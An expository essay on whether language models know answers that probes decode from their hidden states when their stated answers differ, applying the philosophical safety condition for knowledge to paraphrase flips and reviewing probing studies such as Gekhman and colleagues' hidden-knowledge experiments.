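# Knowledge in language models when hidden states and answers disagree: where the safety condition applies

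## What it means for a probe and an answer to disagree

A large language model answers questions by predicting text. On the way to an answer, it computes vectors of numbers called hidden states, which researchers with access to the model's internals can read. They do this with a probe, a small classifier they train to pick out some property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Sometimes the probe points to the correct answer while the model outputs a wrong one. Whether the model knows the correct answer in such cases depends partly on how the model works and partly on an older dispute in the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that someone who knows a thing could not easily have been wrong about it.

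In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model for the capital of Australia in ten wordings, from "What is the capital of Australia?" to "I'm visiting Australia's capital, so which city am I going to?" These ten wordings are the *wording set*. The model correctly answers Canberra on seven and incorrectly answers Sydney on the other three, but a probe on its hidden states ranks Canberra above Sydney on all ten. A *flip* is a change from a correct to an incorrect answer, or back, when only the wording changes. A *divergence* is a case where the answer decoded from the hidden states differs from the answer the model gives, as happens three times in this example.

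Flips of this kind are common in real models. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several paraphrases each, after filtering out paraphrases that changed the meaning. They also removed randomness from the models' choice of words, so that only the wording could change the answer. Overall accuracy typically moved by five points or less. Underneath that average, up to 23% of questions switched between correct and incorrect, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets drew conflicting answers. (The newest models they tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, so the rates may not carry over to current ones.)

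Whether a model passes also depends on which of Faghih and colleagues' scoring rules is applied. The Canberra model, with an average accuracy of 70%, passes by majority vote or if it has to answer only one wording correctly, but fails if it has to answer every wording correctly. They treat the one-wording score as an approximate upper bound on what the model knows, and the every-wording score as its reliable knowledge.

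### From prompt to answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how this lets a model answer questions. Given the text "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" followed by "A:", a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles". When "Charles" is added to the text and the model runs again, it assigns a high probability to "Darwin". Answers are likely continuations of questions because the training text contains many questions followed by answers.

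Most current models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a network that Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* describes step by step. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and combines it with information about the token's position. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Small models have about a dozen layers, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 126 and uses 16,384 numbers per token. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from the vectors of earlier tokens, weighted by relevance, and a small feedforward network processes the result. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so after several layers the vector for a question mark can carry information about Australia, capitals, and what sort of word should come next. The vector at a given layer and token position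 is called a hidden state.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix, which yields one score $u_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The model then picks a token, either by a random draw or, in "greedy" decoding, by taking the most probable one.

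Under greedy decoding, a small change in probabilities can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the two most probable answers are Canberra and Sydney, each a single token, with scores $u_C$ and $u_S$. The ratio of their probabilities is $e^{u_C - u_S}$. If the scores are 6.1 and 6.0, Canberra is about 1.1 times as probable as Sydney, and the model answers Canberra. If rewording the question lowers Canberra's score by 0.2, the ratio falls to about 0.9, and the model answers Sydney.

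Changing the wording changes the hidden states. The output probabilities are a fixed function of the last hidden state, so two wordings that lead to different greedy answers must have different last hidden states. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) traces some real flips through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to earlier hidden states as if they were final. In the later layers, the resulting predictions shifted towards the correct answer under the original wording and towards the wrong one under the paraphrase. So when the Canberra probe gives the same verdict ten times, it does so even though the hidden states vary.

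### Reading a hidden state with a probe

A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. It takes a hidden state $h$, multiplies each number in it by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squashes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top} h + b)$$

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run them through the model, and store the hidden states from some layer. They then adjust $w$ and $b$, without changing the model, until $p$ is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead uses this formula to predict whether a hidden state transplanted from one run of a model into another will rescue the answer. It takes the standard precautions of training on equal numbers of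 positive and negative cases and scoring the probe only on questions left out of training.

A probe this simple can work because, in many models, true and false statements fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the space of hidden states. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, and false near false, then a model predicts the next words better when it tracks whether the preceding text is true. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern, and a linear boundary between true and false statements emerged.

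Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself. Even simple probes may do some of this. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct result of a sum with over 90% accuracy, including in cases where the model's own output was wrong. The paper considers whether the probes had simply learned to do arithmetic, and concludes that they probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that is already in the hidden states. Information that a probe can recover is best described as *decodable*, which doesn't imply that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes of linear probes in general.

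Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, call the two ways of getting an answer *querying* and *probing*. In their example, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives a high probability to "yes", while a probe on its hidden states favours "no". The two methods also differ in what the model is given. Querying gives it the question alone. Probing, as usually done, gives it the question with a candidate answer attached, and the probe scores the result. The Canberra probe would work this way, with one run for Canberra, one for Sydney, and a comparison of the two scores. So the probe reads hidden states that the model computed from an input that already included the right answer. Some of the disagreement between probe and answer may just reflect the difference between recognising a name and coming up with it.

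The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, which *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines as the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Suppose a probe gives three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, because it depends on the order of the scores and not their size. A probe that compares answers across different questions can do well by detecting which questions are easy. The Canberra probe avoids this because it compares two answers to the same question.

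The example assumes the probe's perfect record over ten wordings, and published results differ on whether probes stay accurate when questions are reworded. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe kept an AUC of 0.926 on new questions with reworded answers, though the rewording mostly added a stock phrase such as "To be precise" to the front. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), rewording the questions lowered the AUC from nearly perfect to between 0.52 and 0.59.

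### The stopped clock and the four cases

Under the safety condition, a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. "Easily" refers to situations close to the actual one, in which the person forms the belief in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's case of a woman who looks at a clock at noon. The clock reads noon, but it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes sooner or later, so she does not know that it's noon.

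Philosophers state the safety condition in several ways that differ in how much error they allow. It bears on the Canberra model because a user who typed one wording could easily have typed another. Judged by its answers, the model is in the same position as the woman with the clock, since it answers "Sydney" to three of the ten nearby wordings, although the probe decodes the correct city for all ten.

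Each wording falls into one of four cases. "State right" means that the probe decodes the correct answer from the hidden state.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **State right** | The probe ranks Canberra first and the model answers Canberra. Seven of the ten wordings. | The probe ranks Canberra first and the model answers Sydney. Three of the ten. |
| **State wrong** | The probe ranks Sydney first, yet the model answers Canberra. None of the ten. | The probe ranks Sydney first and the model answers Sydney. None of the ten. |

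The bottom row is empty only because the example was built that way. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a small real experiment that fills all four cells. Llama-3.2-3B was asked in five different wordings to count repeated tokens, and the correct count was 10. For each wording, the paper records the model's answer and the number that the logit lens reads from the hidden state entering layer 26. The original wording gave a state of 10 and an answer of 14. A "how many" wording gave 10 for both, and two others each gave 8 for both. A "tally" wording gave a state of 8 and an answer of 10, so the model answered correctly even though its late hidden state, read this way, favoured a wrong number. Both the state and the answer changed with the wording, though this is one small model on one task, and the logit lens is a rougher tool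 than a trained probe.

The bottom-left cell, where the answer is right and the state wrong, deserves more attention than it gets. On two of the three question sets that Liu and colleagues used, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Their models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, are now old and weak, but researchers still disagree about whether hidden states or outputs give the better reading. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report an average relative gap of 40% in favour of the hidden states. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found the model's output ahead on all three of their knowledge benchmarks but behind on a fourth test, TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

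The table raises three questions. The first is whether the safety condition for knowledge applies to the model's hidden states or to its assertions. If it applies to hidden states, the whole top row counts in the model's favour, and the Canberra model may know the capital even while it answers Sydney. If it applies to assertions, the three wrong answers also count against the seven right ones, because the model could easily have given a wrong answer each time it gave a right one.

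Another question is whether the top-right cell, where the probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, has anything to do with honesty. A near-tie between two scores can produce this pattern, which looks like a lie, and so can a probe that computes part of the answer itself. Honesty also differs from truthfulness, since a speaker can sincerely report a false belief. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the two coincide when the system has enough information to guess correctly and its model of the world is accurate enough to use that information.

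*Latent knowledge* is what a model represents about the world but does not reliably report. For someone trying to extract it, a divergence between the probe and the model's answer shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one if nobody knows the correct answer. Trusting the probe seems obviously right in the Canberra example because anyone can look up the capital of Australia.

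## Safety stated for hidden states and for assertions

The best-known defenders of the safety condition are the philosophers Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. All three state it for a person's beliefs, not for hidden states or assertions. Anyone who applies it to the Canberra model has to decide what stands in for the belief and what counts as using the same method again.

### Three formulations

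Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, quotes Sosa's version, on which a belief that *p* is safe if the person would "not easily" hold it "without it being the case that p". Sosa also put this as a conditional: if S were to believe *p*, *p* would be true. In symbols:

$$B(p) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} p$$

The usual way to evaluate such a conditional is to find the closest possible world in which S believes *p* and check whether *p* is true there. For a true belief, that world is the actual one, so every true belief would count as safe, even the one based on the stopped clock. *Beware of Safety* (Piller, 2019) avoids this by requiring *p* to be true across a range of close worlds in which S believes it.

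Williamson's version says that if one knows, "one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". He later made it broader. If someone knows *p* on a certain basis, then in any close case, whatever they believe that is close to *p*, on a basis close to the original one, must also be true. (A "basis" here is roughly a method.)

Pritchard's safety condition allows some error. In 2005 he required the belief to be true "in nearly all, if not all, nearby possible worlds" where the person forms it in the same way. By 2009 he required it to be true in most nearby worlds and in all the very close ones.

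Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson defends this by appealing to how people ordinarily talk about safety. If a bullet hits someone, that person wasn't safe from bullets, however small the risk was. And a person who is safe from each possible gunman is safe from all of them together. Neither inference works if "safe" only means "at small risk", because a person at small risk can still be hit, and small risks add up. For example, a model with a 5% chance of error on each of 20 independent questions has a $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, chance of getting all 20 right. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) argues that safety depends on which worlds are close, not on probabilities. A wording of a question that few people type would therefore count as much as a popular one, as long as it is close.

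The three agree that only errors made by the same method count. The usual example is Robert Nozick's case of a grandmother who sees that her grandchild is well. Had the child been ill, the family would have kept her away and told her the child was well, and she would have believed them. She still knows that the child is well, because that error would have come from hearsay rather than from looking.

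John Hawthorne surveyed the debate over what makes a world close and found no agreement, according to the summary in 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*. Philosophers have understood closeness as chance, as ordinary danger and as similarity, with different results. Williamson sometimes says that we may need to judge whether a person knows before we can judge which cases are close. Bogardus, who thinks that knowledge doesn't require safety, leaves Williamson out because no counterexample could count against such a view. A wording set avoids the problem by listing the close cases in advance.

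### Two definitions

Let $Q$ be the wording set for a question and $c$ the correct answer. For each wording $q$ in $Q$, let $R(q)$ be the answer decoded from the hidden states and $A(q)$ the answer the model asserts. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for no answer, as when a model says it isn't sure. With no tolerance for error, the two versions are:

$$\text{State safety:}\quad R(q) \in \{c, \varnothing\} \ \text{ for every } q \in Q$$

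$$\text{Assertion safety:}\quad A(q) \in \{c, \varnothing\} \ \text{ for every } q \in Q$$

Both assess a correct answer that the model has given under at least one wording. A model that declines all ten wordings has asserted nothing, so it has given no answer that could be safe or unsafe.

In the Canberra example, $R(q)$ is Canberra for all ten wordings, so state safety holds. But $A(q)$ is Canberra for seven of them and Sydney for the other three, so assertion safety fails.

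Tolerating some error makes the second verdict less clear. If three answers in ten are wrong, the model is not right in "nearly all" cases, but it is right in "most". Under Pritchard's 2009 version, the result depends on which three wordings fail. Suppose the user types "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model would have answered Sydney to "What's Australia's capital?" The answer is unsafe because the two wordings are very close. If the model fails only on long, chatty wordings, such as the one about visiting the capital, the same answer may be safe. Strict assertion safety gives one verdict for the whole set, but under Pritchard's version the answer to one wording can be safe while the identical answer to another is unsafe.

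### Rewording never changes the fact

These definitions differ from the philosophers' formulas in one respect. They require that the model never give a wrong answer, rather than that *p* be true wherever the person believes *p*.

The change is necessary because rewording a question doesn't alter the facts. According to *Modal Security* (2020), a belief can be unsafe because the fact could easily have been otherwise while the person went on believing it. If Australia had nearly moved its capital last week, a belief that the capital is Canberra might be unsafe in this way. But Canberra is the capital under all ten wordings, so the model is right whenever it answers "Canberra". Sosa's conditional therefore holds. It would also hold for a model that tossed a coin between Canberra and Sydney, because the Sydney answers aren't cases of believing that the capital is Canberra.

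Philosophers first met this problem in mathematics. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* repeats Pritchard's example of Mathema, who multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that produces numbers at random, and happens to get 156. Since 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, Mathema could not have believed this falsely, yet he clearly doesn't know it.

Facts that could have been different raise the same problem if they hold in all the close worlds. *Global Safety* gives the example of a colour-blind man who sees a frog and believes that it is green. All the frogs in the area are green, and frogs of other colours could not easily have got there, so his belief is true in every close world even though he can't tell green from red. Likewise, Australia's capital could have been another city, but it is the same city in any case that differs from the actual one only in how someone phrased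 the question.

The standard repair is to count other false beliefs that the same method could have produced. Mathema could easily have come to believe that 12 × 13 is 157. It is hard to say which other beliefs matter. Pritchard counts every belief formed on the same basis. If the basis is "running this model", a wrong answer about the boiling point of mercury would count against its belief about Canberra, and no current model would know anything. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that his version doesn't solve the original problem either. Williamson counts beliefs in propositions close to *p*, without saying much about what makes them close.

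*Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* gives a rule that suits models better. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. If the question is which city is Australia's capital, the false answer "Sydney" is relevant to safety, but a false belief about the boiling point of mercury is not. The two definitions above follow this rule.

The safety condition can still let bad methods through. The paper discusses a calculator that calls every number prime. Sam enters a number that happens to be prime and believes the calculator. He could not easily have gone wrong about that number, because the calculator would never have said it wasn't prime. Similarly, a model that answers "Canberra" to every question about capitals would pass the ten-wording test when asked about Australia. The paper's more ambitious reply is to widen the question to which numbers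 are prime, since Sam could easily have gone wrong about that. For the model, this would mean also asking about the capitals of other countries.

Widening the safety condition also has a limit. In an example that Zhao takes from Sven Bernecker, Mia asks a football fan in a bar about a match and learns that it was a draw. Fans there are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores. Mia seems to know that it was a draw, even though the fan could easily have given her a false score. One defence of safety is that the score answers a different question from who won. By the same reasoning, a model can be safe about Australia's capital and wrong about the year the city was founded.

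Piller thinks the philosophers' formulas confuse a belief that stays true in close worlds with a believer who is safe from error. He argues that only the believer's safety matters to someone who wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, and that this safety requires the ability to tell the relevant possibilities apart. State safety and assertion safety are closer to this second idea, but they test only part of it. The model that always says "Canberra" can't tell one country's capital from another's, and a wording set about Australia would never reveal this. So passing either test may be necessary for knowledge, but it isn't sufficient.

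### Refusals

Neither definition requires an answer every time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees a car and correctly believes it is approaching. In a close world, she turns to look at a squirrel and forms no belief about the car. Her actual belief is still safe, because she has no false belief about the car in that world. Likewise, a model that answers "Canberra" to one wording and "I'm not sure" to the other nine is assertion-safe.

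Steadiness comes from another condition, which Nozick called *adherence*. It says that if *p* is true, the person believes it, and that this holds across a range of close worlds:

$$p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B(p)$$

Over a wording set, adherence requires $A(q) = c$ for every $q$. In general, a belief can be adherent and still unsafe, because the person might also believe *p* in close worlds where it is false. A wording set includes no such worlds, so if the model gives a single answer to each wording, adherence rules out wrong answers and therefore guarantees safety.

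The every-wording score that Faghih and colleagues use therefore tests adherence. They grade factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a model gets no credit for a question if it declines any wording of it. They also report how often paraphrases of the same question receive different grades. For GPT-3.5, this happened with 39.8% of questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That figure includes questions the model answered correctly under some wordings and declined under others, which safety allows, so it isn't a rate of unsafe answers.

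Refusals also affect the tolerant version of safety. Pritchard counts only worlds where the person forms a belief. If a model answers four of the ten wordings and gets one of those wrong, its error rate is one in four, not one in ten.

A probe that ranks Canberra against Sydney always picks one, whereas the model may decline to answer. A direct comparison can make the model look steadier just because it declines to answer the hard wordings, or less steady if the scoring counts declining as failure. A fair comparison would either make the model choose or let the probe abstain when its two scores are nearly equal.

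### Where the method begins and ends

Under greedy decoding, a model normally gives the same answer whenever it gets the same text. If the method is "running this model on these exact words", the model can't easily produce anything else, so all seven Canberra answers are safe. The test is informative only if the method covers more than one wording. But if the method is as broad as "asking a language model", almost no answer will be safe. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing the right level of detail the *generality problem*.

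In a case from *Global Safety*, Tom takes his temperature with a thermometer picked at random from a box, and it happens to be the only one that works. His belief is safe if his method is using that particular thermometer, but not if his method is picking one from the box, and the paper takes it as clear that he doesn't know his temperature. A user who happens to pick one of the seven good wordings seems to be in much the same position as Tom.

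Bogardus's work suggests an objection to testing safety over a set of wordings. In one case he discusses, a man drinks pure water next to someone who has just won the lottery and would have poisoned the water if she had lost. Bogardus argues that cases like this lead us to confuse danger just before a belief forms with danger in forming it. One could say the same about a user who nearly typed a bad wording. Testing safety over a set of wordings means rejecting that argument and treating the choice of wording as part of the method, just as picking a thermometer is part of Tom's method.

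Where the method ends matters even more, because it separates state safety from assertion safety. If the method runs from the question to the finished answer, "Sydney" is a false result of the same method that produced "Canberra", so each correct answer could easily have been wrong. If the method ends at layer 20, where a probe reads the hidden state, the later layers only put into words an answer the model had already reached. "Sydney" would then be an error in expression, as when a teacher who knows the exam is on Thursday says "Tuesday" by mistake.

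In all the philosophers' formulas, the method ends at the belief. That works for the teacher, since her belief about the exam is clearly different from the word she produced. For a model, it doesn't determine where the method ends until someone has shown which part of the computation, if any, is the belief. Choosing between hidden states and assertions means choosing where the method ends, and the safety condition doesn't specify that point.

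### Which hidden state, and how to read it

Wordings that produce different answers must have different last hidden states, and wordings that produce the same answer almost always do too. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that any two different prompts almost always have different last hidden states in standard transformers.

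Their proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a vanishingly small set of them. They rule out the first option by constructing one set of weights for which it isn't zero. If the weights are drawn at random, the two prompts therefore have different final hidden states with probability one, and they show that ordinary training preserves this. Deliberate choices such as rounding the numbers can break the guarantee. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer.

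So what stays the same across the ten Canberra wordings can only be the result of reading the hidden states in a certain way. A claim about state safety has to name a layer $\ell$, a token position $t$ and a readout $g$, which is the rule that turns the vector into an answer:

$$R(q) = g\big(h_{\ell,t}(q)\big)$$

(For a probe that scores candidate answers, $g$ compares hidden states from separate runs, one for each candidate.)

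Some readouts make the test worthless. Suppose the readout applies the model's own output matrix to the final layer at the last token before the answer, and $g$ picks the highest-scoring token. For one-token answers under greedy decoding, $R(q)$ then equals $A(q)$, so state safety and assertion safety are the same. At the other extreme, $g$ could be a lookup table that lists the ten hidden states and gives "Canberra" for each. Since the states are all different, such a table could return the right answer to any question, and would make even a model with random weights state-safe. The test can tell us about the model only if the readout is simple and researchers fix it before testing it on new questions.

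Even at the final layer, a probe can disagree with the model's answer if it uses different weights from the output matrix. Suppose the gap between the scores for Canberra and Sydney is the sum of two numbers in the last hidden state:

$$u_C - u_S = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose $h_1$ is 0.4 under all ten wordings, while $h_2$ is −0.3 under seven of them and −0.5 under the other three. The gap is then 0.1 for the seven wordings and −0.1 for the three, so the model answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times. A probe that reads only $h_1$ gets Canberra every time. The final hidden state determines the model's next-token probabilities, but it also contains information that can't be recovered from them.

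### Neither version entails the other

The Canberra model shows that state safety can hold where assertion safety fails. Zhao discusses a case of the reverse, from José Zalabardo. Novak, who says he works for MI6, wrongly believes that MI6 secretly keeps living brains in vats. To hide this from his friend Roger, he tells him that MI6 keeps no such brains, which is true. He would say the same in every close case, so his testimony is steady and correct even though the belief behind it is false.

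A model could match Novak's pattern if the probe decoded Sydney under all ten wordings and the model answered Canberra every time. This wouldn't require any intention to mislead, because the probe might read a layer where Sydney, a common mistake, is still the leading answer before later layers correct it. A model could also produce the same result by declining to answer under exactly those wordings where the decoded answer is wrong.

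| Model | Decoded answers | Asserted answers | State safety | Assertion safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra model | Canberra 10 | Canberra 7, Sydney 3 | Holds | Fails |
| Novak's pattern | Sydney 10 | Canberra 10 | Fails | Holds |
| Cautious model | Canberra 7, Sydney 3 | Canberra 7, no answer 3 | Fails | Holds |

Deriving one version from the other requires an extra premise about how the model's answers relate to what the probe decodes. If $A(q)$ is always either $R(q)$ or a refusal, then state safety guarantees assertion safety. The converse requires a stronger premise, that the model asserts the decoded answer under every wording. The cautious model meets the first premise but still fails state safety, and it doesn't meet the stronger one because it gives no answer under three of the wordings.

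## Evidence that models encode answers they do not give

The Canberra example is hypothetical, but Liu and colleagues (2023) found that probes and answers can also disagree in real models. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether a probe could find correct answers that a model usually fails to give. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained a probe on the hidden states at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut's capital. Then they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions. The gains were large where the model was mostly wrong or no single answer was clearly most common, and small where the model was mostly right.

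Part of that gain comes from how Orgad and colleagues grouped the questions. One group contains questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time. Choosing the most common answer fails on nearly all of these, so almost any other rule looks good by comparison. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely beat a simple score based on the model's output probabilities, except when the two tasks needed similar skills.

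Gekhman and colleagues raise a further problem with this kind of evidence. Most earlier studies tested whether a probe could classify single statements as true or false. A probe might do this by detecting that the model is uncertain, and recognising one answer as wrong doesn't require knowing which is right.

### Knowledge as ranking

Their own definition compares answers to the same question. It starts with a fact that has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Let $Q$ be all paraphrases of the question about that fact. The plausible answers are all the ways of naming something of the right type, here a city, and some of them are correct ("Paris", "the city of Paris"). Pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, and call the set of pairs $\Omega$. A scoring function $S(q, a)$ uses the model to give each answer a number.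 For one wording $q$, the score is the share of pairs that $S$ puts in the right order:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

The model's knowledge of the fact, $K$, is the average over all the wordings:

$$K = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} K_q$$

A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if $K = 1$ and 0 otherwise, so it requires a perfect ranking under every wording. $K_q$ is the same as the AUC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure.

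Knowledge in this sense is relative to a scoring function. *External* functions may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while *internal* functions may also use hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average $K$ than every external one, by a margin too large to be noise. A study needs only one good probe as the internal function, but it can test only a few of the possible external functions that the probe must beat.

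Gekhman and colleagues tried three ways to score an answer from the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of generating the answer after the question, which is the product of its token probabilities. The second adjusts this probability for length, because longer answers have more token probabilities below 1 to multiply. The third is P(True): they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability it gives to the "correct" option.

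### Three models and 1,000 samples per question

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess, unlike capital cities, of which there are only about 200. For each question they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, and used another model, Qwen2.5 14B, to judge which were correct. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, so they added it by hand.

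They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions, with one right and one wrong answer to each, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. Without that restriction, most right answers would come from questions the model can answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe might then learn to detect familiar topics instead of correct answers.

The probe gave a higher average $K$ than all three external functions for every model and relation. On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external function (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

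The gap makes less difference to accuracy than those figures suggest. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right on average, compared with 23.7% for picking the sample with the highest probe score and 22.3% for picking the one with the highest generation probability. Neither way of picking could succeed on 56% of the questions, because all 1,000 samples were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing reference answers to the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

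On 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. An answer with a 0.3% chance on each draw would turn up at least once in 1,000 draws about 95% of the time, so most of these answers are probably rarer than that. Humans had added the correct answers in these cases, but the probe had no examples from which to learn to recognize such additions, because both the right and the wrong answers in its training data came from the model. Chance may still explain some of the cases. If a model gives only three different wrong answers to a question, a probe that ranks at random will put the added one first a quarter of the time.

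### The Volvo B58

One question Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. They show the scores for two correct answers and four wrong ones, which form eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Generation probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
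| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none, so it orders three of the eight pairs of correct and wrong answers correctly. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which leaves two pairs in the correct order. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

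A probe can have a perfect $K$ and still be very uncertain, because $K$ does not account for the size of the scores. The probe gives its top answer only 0.465, so a classifier that accepted everything above 0.5 would reject the whole list. "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". The result also has a simpler explanation, since both correct answers repeat the word "Volvo" from the question and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that checked for that word would also have got eight out of eight.

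### Generating an answer and verifying one

P(True) was the best external function for every model and relation, and Llama's gap is so small because of it. Llama's probe leads the other two external functions by considerably more. So a model's output reflects at least two abilities, since a model may fail to produce an answer but still recognize it when someone proposes it.

This makes assertion safety ambiguous, because a model might be safe on a generation question ("Which company makes the Volvo B58?") but not on a verification question ("Does Volvo Buses make the Volvo B58?"), or the reverse. Verification isn't always safer, since Gemma would say yes to both Volvo Buses and BMW if it answered according to its P(True) scores.

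Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, examined whether this gap originates in training. They invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. When training continued on unrelated material, the models' ability to generate the facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. When the researchers changed a fact, the models switched to generating the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

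They found a similar gap in much larger models. When asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When asked to verify scores, it accepted 80% of true ones and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. Much of this difference arises because verification has only two possible answers. A model that remembered half the scores and guessed at random on the rest would verify 75% correctly, which leaves about nine points to explain. The gap remained with more reasoning effort, but it nearly vanished for heavily documented facts such as recent stock-index prices. Gekhman and colleagues' questions about spouses and record labels are closer to the basketball scores, so their results may overstate the gap for well-known facts like Australia's capital.

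Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, doubt that hidden knowledge is missing from models' outputs. Without using probes, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can supply it after reading the passage that preceded it in the source text, and as *known* if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly. Two questions follow the order of the source text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reverse it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

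GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer at once, and 11–12% when they could reason first. When models had to generate the answer, reverse questions were harder than the others for nearly all of them. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder.

Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only to a probe. Gekhman and colleagues can't exclude this for their 7.2%, because all 1,000 samples for a question came from the same prompt. If Calderon and colleagues are right, that prompt failed to bring out the knowledge in those cases, and the hidden states have no special advantage over the model's output across all prompts.

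### Better baselines and larger models

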